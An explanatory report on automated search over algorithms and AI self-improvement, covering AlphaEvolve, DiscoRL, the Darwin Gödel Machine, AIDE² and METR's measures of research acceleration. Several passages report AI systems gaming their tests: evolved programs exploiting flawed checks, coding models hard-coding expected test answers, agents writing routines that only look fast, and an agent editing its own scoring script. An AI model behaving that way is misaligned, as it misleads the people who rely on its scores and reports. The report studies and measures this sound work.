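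The theorem therefore rules out a search method that is best for every possible problem. Algorithm search could still work in practice, because real problems are not a random sample of all possible ones. Similar programs have unrelated scores in nearly all possible problems, but in real programming problems, a slightly edited version of a good program is much more likely to be good than a random program is. A search can exploit this, as evolution did.

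A related theorem about learning shows that if every possible pattern in the world counts equally, all learning algorithms do equally well on cases they haven't seen. Whoever designs a test of general intelligence therefore has to decide which tasks count for more.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made this choice explicit in a definition they published in 2007. They score a candidate by

Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ),

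where the sum covers every environment μ that a computer could generate, V(μ) is the reward the candidate can expect there, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Simpler environments count for more, and an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. But no program can calculate K for every environment, so a search can't use the definition directly. Any practical test has to replace it with a limited set of tasks, and the search may find ways to do well on those tasks without becoming more intelligent in general.

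### High scores without the ability

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories of evolved programs that did something their designers hadn't intended. In one, researchers used an evolutionary system to repair a faulty sorting program. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. The system found a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains no numbers out of order.

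Lehman and colleagues selected the most striking stories from 90 submissions, so the collection doesn't show how often this happens. However, they think digital evolution probably surprises people most often by selecting for something other than what the researcher intended. Modern language models trained on coding problems have also sometimes written code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers without solving the problem.

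Searching through more candidates can make a flawed test more misleading. Suppose one candidate in a million exploits a flaw in the test and one in 100 million has the desired ability. A search through ten million candidates will find about ten that exploit the flaw and probably none with the ability. As the ability gets rarer, candidates that exploit the flaw have to be rarer still for a high score to be good evidence of the ability.

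In the program repair cases that Lehman and colleagues describe, researchers eventually fixed the problem by changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour, which relies on someone noticing the problem. An empty list is obviously wrong, but a new learning algorithm that does well because of a subtle flaw in a benchmark could look like a real advance. Holding back some tests helps, as long as the search doesn't use them so often that it starts selecting for their flaws too.

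### Research without an automatic score

Many important questions in AI research have no automatic test. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied how AI agents handle such questions, using the central research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data that differs from what it was built to handle.

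For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate credits for experiments. It could search the web, but the papers that answered the questions weren't public. The original authors then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one of the agent's papers a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

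The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and fixing faults in rented hardware. Their judgement was much weaker. Within 14 hours, the agent working on the detector had tried six approaches and rejected each based on small tests. It had 110 hours left before its original deadline, but instead of changing course again, it argued that no such detector could exist, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

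Agents had already beaten human experts at several research tasks with an automatic score, such as training a small language model more efficiently. This contrast suggests that the lack of a score was a large part of the problem, although the open-ended questions were probably harder in other ways too.

Two papers are very little evidence. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But a second trial of the detector question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in similar ways, so the result wasn't limited to one model. It is also unclear how much AI progress depends on questions like these. If most of it comes from improving well-defined scores, agents could speed it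 up a lot without good judgement about open-ended research.

Human experts don't give very precise scores either. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. An algorithm search that relied on this kind of review would need many reviewers for each candidate, and they would take weeks to respond.

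### Many benchmarks, self-made tasks and learned judges

Combining many benchmarks makes it harder for a candidate to score well by exploiting a flaw in one of them. It can also reduce noise. If a candidate is half a point better on each of 16 benchmarks, and the noise in each is independent, detecting the improvement takes four runs using the average, compared with 63 using a single benchmark. In practice, the noise is partly shared, because one unlucky training run can lower every score. Averaging also hides specialised improvements. If the half-point gain is on only one of the 16, detecting it in the average would take about 1,000 runs. And a fixed set of benchmarks stops being useful once candidates get nearly everything right.

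If a search creates its own tasks, they can get harder as the candidates improve. In a game like Go, a program can play against copies of itself, so its opponent is always about as strong as it is, and the rules determine the winner. Outside games, the search needs some way to decide which tasks are worth solving, or it could produce endless puzzles that are hard but useless. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) discusses several systems that generate their own challenges, and points out that people still largely specify what counts as novel or interesting.

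A learned judge is a model that predicts how good a candidate will turn out to be, so the search doesn't have to wait for the real result. Its errors are more dangerous than ordinary noise, which averages out when a test is repeated. A judge that overrates a certain kind of candidate will do so every time, and the search will favor those candidates. Cao and Yang therefore think developers should regularly correct such judges against real outcomes. They cite Eurisko, an early program that revised its own rules of thumb, some of which survived because they received undeserved credit.

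The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had access to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts. Both papers were bad, and one reviewer, a separate agent that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance. But a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well, and most of this one's verdicts were "Weak Reject", which was too generous. Another AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight. A search that selected papers by that reviewer's score would presumably have learned to produce papers that scored well, whether or not they were good.

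All these remedies require a correct verdict for the score to approximate. Cao and Yang distinguish two cases in which that verdict is missing. In the first, the standard is clear but the result takes a long time, as in a drug trial. In the second, nobody can yet say what the standard should be, because a new concept may be valuable mainly for questions that people can't ask without it. Entropy, for instance, let scientists express regularities that earlier concepts didn't capture. Cao and Yang call the difficulty of judging such ideas the verifier gap, and the difficulty of inventing them the vocabulary gap.

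A proposed partial test for a new concept is whether it shortens the solutions to a family of problems by more than the length of its own description. For example, a 50-line function that saves ten lines in each of 20 programs saves 150 lines overall. The concept should also let the same amount of searching solve some problems that were previously out of reach. This test is reasonable when the problems are already known, but it can't measure a concept's value for problems that nobody has thought of. For those, the proposal is to keep a varied population of ideas for long enough that some may turn out to be useful, as science does when researchers follow their curiosity.

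Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how often AI research needs new concepts of this kind. A search for more efficient training may not need them for some time. The transformer, for example, was a new way of organising a network, but researchers could recognise its value with existing scores.

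## What has automated search over algorithms found so far?

Automated searches have found new network designs, training rules and mathematical results, as well as faster code, nearly always on problems where a program could score each candidate. Some of these discoveries beat the best human work. However, the published savings in training a leading AI model are only around 1%, and public records of algorithmic progress showed no clear acceleration up to August 2026.

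### Before language models

The first large searches were for better neural network designs. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2017) trained one network to propose designs for others, choosing details such as the size of each filter and which layers connect. They used 800 graphics processors at once to test 12,800 candidates on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. The best design got 3.65% of the test images wrong, compared with 3.74% for the best similar human-made design.

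Choosing designs at random worked nearly as well as more elaborate methods. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, picked designs at random from the search space of a leading method. Their networks averaged 2.85% errors on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.76% for the leading method, and slightly outperformed it on a language task. Much of the value therefore came from the search space, which people had filled with components that already worked well. Engineers adopted some of the designs found by search, including the starting point for EfficientNet (2019), a popular family of image classifiers. The transformer, which people designed, has since replaced many of these designs.

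*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) removed most of this human help. It searched over whole learning programs made of simple mathematical operations, starting from empty programs. Good programs can be as rare as one in a trillion in that space, so the team used tiny image tasks that let each processor core test thousands of programs a second. The search rediscovered linear models, then small neural networks trained by gradient descent, and then some known refinements, such as averaging the weights over time. Researchers already had better versions of all of these, so the result was useful mainly as a demonstration.

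Researchers have also searched for a better optimiser, the rule that adjusts a network's weights during training. In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) replaced the usual formula with a small network that calculates from the gradients how far to move each weight. Training this network took about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's AI chip). They reported that it was more than four times as fast as Adam, the usual optimiser, on half of their test tasks, but did badly on models much larger than those it was trained on. VeLO did not replace Adam, and when Rezk and colleagues (2023) tested it independently, they found it no faster than its competitors at reducing the training loss.

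The search behind Lion was smaller and had more practical success. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), Xiangning Chen, Chen Liang and colleagues began with AdamW, a common version of Adam, and evolved short programs from it for about 3,000 TPU-days. They then simplified the winning program by hand to produce Lion. Lion moves every weight up or down by the same amount at each step and needs less memory than AdamW. In their tests it cut the computation needed to train some image models by up to a factor of five, but its advantage on language models was much smaller. Google used it for an advertising model, and the company MosaicML trained its MPT-7B language model with it, but AdamW remained the usual choice.

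### How a language model replaces random mutation

In late 2023, Google DeepMind published FunSearch, which evolves programs using a language model's edits instead of random ones. Its best-known result is on the problem of choosing as many points as possible from a grid with three possible values per coordinate, without any three lying on a line. In eight dimensions, the largest known set had been 496 points, and FunSearch found a program that constructs a set of 512.

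AlphaEvolve, its successor, extends the method to much larger programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that works as follows.

1. A person writes the evaluator and a complete starting program, which can be very crude, and marks the blocks that the system may change.
2. The system keeps the programs it has tested in a database, along with their scores. It draws one program to be the parent and a few others as inspiration.
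3. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, with instructions and any useful background, such as equations or research papers.
4. A language model answers with an edit, which names a passage in the parent and gives the text to replace it.
5. The system applies the edit and runs the child program on easy or small tests. Children that do well go on to harder tests.
6. The child enters the database with its scores, which affect how likely it is to become a parent.

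AlphaEvolve keeps good programs of many types. It also maintains several populations that evolve partly in isolation, so that the database doesn't fill up with near-copies of the current best program.

The language model's edits can combine changes that a random mutation would almost never make together. In an example from the white paper, the parent program trains an image classifier with three blocks of layers. The language model's suggested edit adds more blocks so that the network can learn more complex features, and replaces the Adam optimiser with AdamW so that the larger network doesn't simply memorise its examples.

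With better edits, the search needs fewer candidates. FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 20 lines, used millions of samples from a small language model, and needed tests to take at most 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines with thousands of samples, so each candidate's test can use about 100 hours of computing. If those were hours on an H100, each test would use about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is enough to train a small model but less than a millionth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

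### Results in mathematics

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (square tables of numbers). The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. People already knew of methods that take fewer than 49, but those can't be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices.

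The language model found the new method indirectly, by editing a program that uses gradient descent to search for such methods. The successful version took 15 mutations. The evaluator scored each program on the smallest number of multiplications it reached and on how often it reached that number from different random starts. The second score rewarded improvements in reliability even before a program set a record.

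Novikov and colleagues report improvements for 14 sizes of matrix, each saving between 1% and 5% of the multiplications. These savings are useful but don't change the theory much. Applied repeatedly to n×n matrices, the 48-multiplication method takes a number of steps that grows as n to the power log₄48, or about 2.79. For Strassen's method the power is about 2.81, and mathematicians had proved by 2024 that 2.3713 is possible, but only with methods too slow to be practical for matrices of ordinary size.

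Researchers also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Many of the answers it matched are probably the best possible. Some of the improvements are tiny, such as a bound that moved from 0.380926 to 0.380924, so the 20% figure is mostly evidence that the method applies widely.

The amount of human work behind these results is harder to determine. According to *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, the team could set up most of the mathematical experiments within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts spending many months working out the constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Both accounts may be right, since a question that already has an exact mathematical score needs much less preparation.

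Other groups have built similar systems, so the results don't depend on anything only Google has. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that an open-source system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

### What AlphaEvolve has saved in AI development

Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to improve a kernel in the code that trains its Gemini models. A kernel is a small routine that a chip runs over and over. AlphaEvolve found a more efficient way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces, which made the kernel 23% faster and reduced Gemini's training time by 1%.

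These two figures reveal how much of the training time the kernel took. If its share was f, making it 23% faster reduced that share to f/1.23, a saving of

f × (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.187f.

If making the kernel 23% faster saved 1% of the total training time, the kernel originally took about 5.3% of that time. (If "23% faster" means that the kernel took 23% less time, the figure is about 4.3%.) Eliminating the kernel's running time entirely would therefore have saved only about 5%. A second 23% improvement would save only about 0.8%, because the kernel now takes up less of the training time.

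Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%, most of which would have to come from other parts of the system. If better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year, as Astral Codex Ten's estimate implies, a 1% saving equals a little over three days of normal progress.

AlphaEvolve also found a simple rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. This is like adding 7,000 machines for every million. It is a very good result for one search, but the saving doesn't grow by another 0.7% each year.

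The saving in engineers' time may matter more. Google DeepMind says that optimising a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. In another test, AlphaEvolve sped up an implementation of FlashAttention, a routine that transformers rely on, by up to 32.5%. Compilers already optimise this kind of low-level code heavily, and engineers rarely edit it by hand. A search that does such work in days could find many small speedups that engineers would not otherwise have time to look for.

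### A year of wider use

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an account of the system's first year, covers a much wider range of uses. Google now regularly uses AlphaEvolve to help design its TPUs. AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache (a small, fast memory), work that had previously taken people months. It also achieved a 20% reduction in the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage.

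Some of the largest gains came from outside companies. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformers, and Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, sped up both the training and the use of its models of molecular forces about fourfold. One likely reason is that these programs had received less attention than Gemini's. A search will usually find less to improve in training code that a company has already spent years optimizing. The account gives no new figure for Gemini's training time.

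Google DeepMind chose these examples as the most significant and doesn't say how many other attempts failed. More broadly, METR (2026) notes that reports of AI contributions to optimisation are biased towards successes, and that the size of these contributions is hard to compare with human effort. Still, customers seem to find the method useful enough to try. Google offered AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers in late 2025 and made it generally available in July 2026, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's (2025) announcement.

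A group at UC Berkeley has applied this kind of search to ten problems in computer systems research, and *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng et al.) describes some of them. One involves language models divided into many "experts", only a few of which handle any given word. Some experts are busier than others, so the system occasionally has to redistribute them among its processors. The search found an algorithm that computes the new arrangement five times as fast as the best existing code. The algorithm replaces a slow loop with operations on whole tables of numbers and assigns the experts to processors in a zigzag order.

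The fivefold gain applies only to the time spent planning the arrangement, so it is not directly comparable to Gemini's 1%. How much it speeds up the whole model depends on how often the system plans an arrangement, just as the value of a faster kernel depends on its share of training. In another case from the same work, the search reduced costs by up to half, which is a more direct measure of its value.

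### Searching for a learning rule

DiscoRL is a better test of whether a search can improve how AI learns, rather than how fast its code runs. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for a rule by which a program learns from rewards. Such rules normally tell the program to predict quantities that people have chosen, such as its total future reward. In DiscoRL, the search could invent new quantities to predict and decide how the program should use the predictions.

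The rule is itself a neural network. Many programs use it to learn different games, and the outer loop adjusts the rule in whichever direction would have earned them more reward. The search therefore has a gradient to follow, which most searches over algorithms lack, so it needed far fewer trials. Oh and colleagues say the search took about 64 hours on 1,024 TPU cores to find its best rule for Atari games, with about as much play as three ordinary experiments across all 57 games.

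The new rule beat all earlier published ones on the Atari benchmark, including the rule behind MuZero, one of Google DeepMind's best game-playing systems. It also beat existing rules on a set of games not used in the search. A later version, discovered with 103 games and other environments instead of 57, did even better on unfamiliar tasks, so the improvements showed no sign of running out at that scale.

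This is probably the strongest published example of a search finding a learning rule that beats human designs and works beyond the tasks used to find it. But people still chose the general form of the rule, and the tests were mostly games, so they don't show that a similar search would improve the training of language models.

### Searching for ways to train language models

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied search directly to language model training. In each round, a language model proposes 50 or 80 research ideas in plain English. A model turns each idea into code, and the system runs the experiments and reports the results. Some of the next round's ideas combine earlier successes, and the rest must be new. The share that builds on successes starts at half and rises over ten rounds.

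They tried this on two tasks. The pre-training task was to train a small language model (124 million weights) to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. The post-training task was to improve the mathematical reasoning of an already trained model (1.5 billion weights) within a fixed time.

| | Pre-training time | Post-training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code | 35.9 minutes | 48.0% |
| Best found by search | 19.7 minutes | 69.4% |
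| Best human result | 2.1 minutes | 68.8% |

The post-training result beats the best human entry, which came from a class of Stanford graduate students, by 0.6 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that the training rule worked better here without two of its standard safeguards, and then carefully tuned the settings. This is a useful discovery, but such a small lead after trying hundreds of ideas could easily be partly luck.

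The search did far worse than people on pre-training. It made training 1.8 times as fast, while people had made it 17 times as fast in a public competition called the nanoGPT speedrun. The search achieved about a fifth as many doublings of speed as people did. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the search, since many people had contributed to the human record over more than a year. But the record-setting code was public, so the language models may have learned some of its tricks during training.

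The search also tended to stop improving early. Sonnet reached its best post-training result in the third of ten rounds, and GPT-5 levelled off early too. Only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas as the search continued. Searches with newer models might improve for longer, but Si and colleagues' results don't show how much longer.

They then trained a language model to propose better ideas, using the experimental results as its reward. The average idea improved, but the best ones did not, because the model learned to repeat a few simple changes that were easy to code. The training therefore didn't help with discovery, which depends on the best ideas rather than the average. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), the thesis that includes this work, describes it as part of "a small step" towards AI that isn't limited by the algorithms people can explore.

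### How much comes from the model, and how much from selection

A language model has already learned a lot about programming in training, so a search may succeed mainly because the model's first few proposals are good. A simple check is best-of-N sampling, in which researchers generate many independent proposals and keep the best, without giving the model any results.

Si and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between independent ideas and a full search. On post-training, the best of 50 independent ideas from Sonnet raised accuracy from 48.0% to 60.4%, which is 58% of the gain that the search eventually achieved. On pre-training, the best of 50 independent ideas from Opus reduced the loss from 3.255 to 3.237. The full search reduced it to 3.141, so the best independent idea achieved 16% of the gain.

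Part of the rest comes from the searches trying more ideas, about 150 and 800 respectively. A fairer test on the pre-training task gave GPT-5 the same number of attempts with and without feedback. The two methods began at about the same level, but the search with feedback was clearly ahead from the second round onwards. So selection and feedback improve results beyond what extra attempts alone achieve, at least on this task.

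Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design*, found that good starting material can matter more than a sophisticated search. They gave language models the code of existing optimisation algorithms and used a minimal search that keeps one program, makes one variant of it and retains the better of the two. They compared this method with six others, some of which used more elaborate searches, across three language models and two sets of test problems. It had the best average rank in five of the six combinations of model and problem set. They also cite Gideoni and colleagues (2025), who found that random sampling from a language model was competitive with complex evolutionary systems on several tasks.

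This matches the earlier finding about network designs. In both cases, people had already put much of the useful knowledge into the search space or the starting examples, so a cleverer search method made less difference than expected.

However, a model that writes good first answers isn't always good at improving them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, ran the same evolutionary loop with 15 language models on eight tasks, including planning routes, finding equations and packing items into bins. Each run had 30 generations of ten candidates. Models with better first answers usually finished with better results, but models whose first answers were almost equally good could finish with very different results.

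The best predictor of a run's final result was how often it beat its own previous record, which explained about twice as much of the variation as the quality of its first answers did. Successful models made frequent small improvements to good candidates, while weaker ones jumped between very different candidates and occasionally made a large gain, then went a long time without another. Producing more novel candidates did not help on its own.

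The predictor is partly circular, because a run that keeps setting new records will tend to end with a high score. The more convincing evidence is that when Zhang and colleagues mixed models to change how a search refined its candidates, the search's performance changed as they had predicted. Most of the models they tested were several generations old by late 2026, so the exact proportions may no longer hold.

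The contribution of prior knowledge varies. The model's knowledge seems to supply most of the gain when a few well-known changes are enough, and selection contributes more when many small improvements can be combined. Better models appear to help with both. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve's results improved with stronger language models, whereas FunSearch had gained nothing from larger ones. A search that depends heavily on the model's knowledge may run out of good ideas early, which would fit the levelling off that Si and colleagues observed.

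### Has the rate of discovery risen?

If these searches were greatly speeding up research, public records should improve faster. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looks for such an acceleration in several fields, taking January 2026 as its likely start. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

The clearest acceleration is in finding security flaws. The OpenSSL project, whose software encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. AI discovered at least 18 of those 39. Mathematics has probably accelerated too, although METR finds the acceleration hard to measure. In 2026, AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists.

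For the efficiency of algorithms, METR found no comparable change in any of seven series.

| Series | Recent progress | Contribution credited to AI |
|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT (training a small language model) | About 700 times as fast as in 2019 | Five improvements, a fairly small share of the total |
| CIFAR-10 (training an image classifier) | Latest record cut the time by about 23%, from 2.59 seconds | The latest acknowledged record |
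| Hutter Prize (compressing text) | No new record since October 2023 | None |
| Gurobi (optimisation software) | 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster in its 2022–2025 releases | None |
| MIPLIB (a library of optimisation problems) | Still active, but busiest in 2019–2020 | None stated |
| Stockfish (chess program) | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 | One change that made it 0.6% faster |
| Matrix multiplication (best proven power of n) | From 2.3737 to 2.3713 since 2010 | None |

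This is evidence against a large public acceleration by mid-2026, but some of the series would probably not have shown one even if it had happened. Gurobi had not yet published a yearly figure for 2026, and the Hutter Prize rarely has a new winner. Only nanoGPT and CIFAR-10 directly measure neural network training. AI has contributed improvements to both, but they are unremarkable by past standards. Progress on nanoGPT did pick up in September 2025 after a slow period, and METR thinks unrecorded AI help could explain some of this.

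METR calls the result "somewhat of a puzzle", because individual searches look so successful. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported new records on all five optimisation problems they attempted, using very little computation. Chen and colleagues observe that AI systems have improved themselves most where the evaluator is most reliable, but a lack of good evaluators can't easily explain the puzzle, because all seven series have clear scores.

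METR suggests several other explanations. People may have spent much more on finding security flaws, or current language models may be better suited to that work. Some kinds of progress are also harder to track. AI may also be helping just enough to offset the growing difficulty of these problems, so the rate of progress looks unchanged.

The most important possibility for AI research is that companies are making discoveries and keeping them private. They have more computing power than the people who enter public competitions, and strong commercial reasons not to share what they find. Anthropic has also limited how much its Claude Fable 5 model will help outside users develop frontier language models, which could reduce how much is discovered publicly without slowing the company's own work.

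Companies announce some of their gains. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.6 Sol model launched and monitored the training of a component that speeds up text generation, and that the resulting improvements made generation more than 15% more efficient. This gain is larger than AlphaEvolve's 1% for Gemini, but it reduces the cost of running a finished model, not of training the next one. OpenAI's description doesn't make clear how much of the improvement came from searching over algorithms.

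## Can the search improve the system that does the searching?

Several AI systems have rewritten parts of their own search process and become better at research tasks, but no public experiment has clearly shown this self-improvement accelerating. Most algorithm searches improve something other than the search system, as AlphaEvolve did with the code that trains Gemini. A search can also improve the searcher, for example by finding a better rule for choosing which candidates to develop. Progress accelerates only if these improvements compound, with each better searcher finding the next one with less work. *ReSI* (2026) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems whose improvements compound in this way.

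Even a long series of self-improvements may not compound, because a search tends to find the easy ones first. Suppose each improvement makes the searcher 10% more efficient, but the next improvement of the same size takes 20% more searching. Each round then takes 1.2/1.1, or about 1.09, times as long as the one before. After ten rounds the searcher is 2.6 times as efficient, yet its next improvement takes 2.4 times as long as the first. If each improvement took only 5% more searching than the last, the rounds would get shorter, and after ten of them the next would take 63% as long as the first.

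### Rewriting only after a proof

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite is worthwhile. One part of the program works on its task while another searches for proofs. The proofs start from a formal description of the machine's code, its hardware, its environment and its utility function, which measures how good an outcome is. The machine may change any of its code, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that making the change now has higher expected utility than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. That comparison takes into account the chance that further searching would find a better change.

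A machine might be able to prove that a very simple change is an improvement, such as a sorting routine that gives the same output in fewer steps. Proving this for a change in how an AI system does research is much harder, because the change's value depends on what the system will discover and on how a language model with billions of weights will respond to prompts that nobody has written yet. Gödel's incompleteness theorem also implies that some good rewrites may be unprovable from the machine's axioms. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe such proofs as generally impractical, which is why later systems rely on tests.

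### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known of these later systems is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025. Jeff Clune, who made the case for AI-generating algorithms, is a co-author. The system starts with a simple coding agent, which consists of a language model and a harness, the code that determines what input the model receives, which tools it can use and what happens to its answers. At each step, the system picks an agent from an archive, and that agent modifies its own harness. The new agent then attempts a set of programming problems and, if it still works, enters the archive with its score. Agents with mediocre scores stay in the archive too, in case their modifications become useful later.

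Over 80 steps, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, rose from 20% to 50%. On another coding benchmark, Polyglot, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run cost about $22,000. The language model, the benchmark and the rules for managing the archive stayed the same throughout. The system was therefore finding better ways to use a model that people had already trained, and its performance was limited to what that model could do with an ideal harness.

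The gains don't show that the agents became better at improving themselves. The design relies on the assumption that an agent that solves more programming problems will also be better at rewriting agents, since both jobs involve editing code. This is plausible, but fixing a bug in someone else's project is a different skill from designing a good research agent. One successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, addresses the problem by favoring agents whose descendants do well. Another, Hyperagents, lets the system rewrite its meta agent, the routine that proposes its rewrites.

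*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a controlled test in which Hyperagents designed rewards to train a simulated four-legged robot. The score was 0.372 when the meta agent could improve itself and 0.213 when it couldn't, with five runs of each. Researchers also moved the evolved system to a new task, grading answers to olympiad-level mathematics problems, and held its meta agent fixed. The evolved system achieved an improvement of 0.630, while the initial system achieved none. This is fairly good evidence that a search can produce a better improver, because the benefit appeared on a task from a different field. But these tests compare an evolved improver with the original, and researchers would have to compare several successive improvers to find out whether the process accelerates.

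The same review mentions a narrower case in which feedback did speed up training. Learned optimizers like VeLO can start out random and train one another, and they speed up their own training as they improve. But a random optimizer has a lot of room for easy improvement, so this doesn't show that an already good system would speed up in the same way.

### An agent that rewrites a research agent

Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI ran the most informative of the 2026 experiments. Their system, AIDE², has an outer agent that rewrites the harness of an inner agent. The inner agent tries to improve programs for AI research tasks, such as training a model, solving a combinatorial puzzle or improving another agent's harness. The outer agent used Claude Opus 4.7 and the inner one used Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model. Neither model changed during the experiment.

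While it works, the inner agent sees only a public score for each program it writes, but it is graded on private data. Every version of the agent gets the same dollar budget on a given task, so none can earn a better grade by spending more. A rewrite replaces the current version only if it gets a higher grade. Using private data mattered a lot, since about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that ran well enough to be graded had beaten the current version on the public scores.

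In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. In two more runs of the same experiment, the system accepted only two and four rewrites.

The seven gains average about 0.011 each. Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the normal variation between runs, so one or two of the accepted rewrites may have scored higher by chance. Results on four benchmarks not used for selection are better evidence that the overall improvement was real.

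| Benchmark | Starting agent | Step 47 | Step 85 | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 | 1713 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |

The improvements clearly carried over to new tasks, including weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks. The lead over the human-built agent on FML-Bench is too small to be very meaningful. Most of the improvement came early. By step 47, the agent had made 70% of its eventual gain on ALE-Bench and 96% on FML-Bench. On the other two benchmarks, the step-47 version scored slightly higher than the final one.

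Many of the changes look like good but ordinary engineering. The starting agent was a deliberately pared-down version of an older one. It always worked on its highest-scoring program, and most of its prompts included the full history of what it had tried. The final version divides its effort among five strategies and gives the model a short summary instead of the full history, which makes prompts up to about 50 times shorter. Shorter prompts cost less, so the same budget pays for more attempts. A starting agent with fewer obvious inefficiencies would probably have improved less.

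The new harness also helped stronger models on ALE-Bench. But on MLE-Bench it made no clear difference to Claude Fable 5, the best model there, so some of these gains may shrink as models improve.

A search like this could easily have produced agents that are better at exploiting their tests. Srikanth and colleagues checked for this on a separate set of tasks, in which agents wrote fast routines for graphics processors. They counted a routine as cheating if it looked fast in isolation but crashed, or lost more than half of its speedup, inside a real training program. The cheating rate was 55% for the starting agent, 32% for the final one, and 39% for the human-built agent. The final version also includes a repair to one task's scoring script, which had marked every test case as failed whenever one failed. The repair was harmless, but an agent that can edit its own scoring could also make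 the scoring worse.

None of this tests whether the improvements compound, because the same human-built outer agent made every edit. Each accepted rewrite only became the agent that the next step edited. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test. They put the agent from step 47 in the outer role and compared it with the human-built agent, giving each three runs of 50 steps. The inner agent started from the same code in every run.

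The average final grades were 0.780 with the step-47 agent in charge and 0.782 with the human-built one. The step-47 agent approached its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent. If that difference is real, the gain in speed is large. But the runs varied a lot, and with three for each agent, the test could reliably detect only a difference more than twice the noise between runs. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and say that a decisive test would be prohibitively expensive.

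### Learning where to search from old searches

In *Dream-RSI*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google or Google DeepMind, found a way to test a change to the searcher without running a whole new search, as is normally required. Their system rewrites only the exploration policy, the code that decides which candidates to develop further, how many to try at once and when to stop. Each finished search leaves a tree of candidates with known scores. The system can replay that tree to see how soon another policy would have reached the good candidates, without generating or testing any new ones. After each real search, an agent writes three new versions of the policy, and the version that does best in the replays runs the next search.

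Replaying an earlier search can reveal only candidates that the search already produced. A policy that would have found new ones gets no credit for them until it runs a real search.

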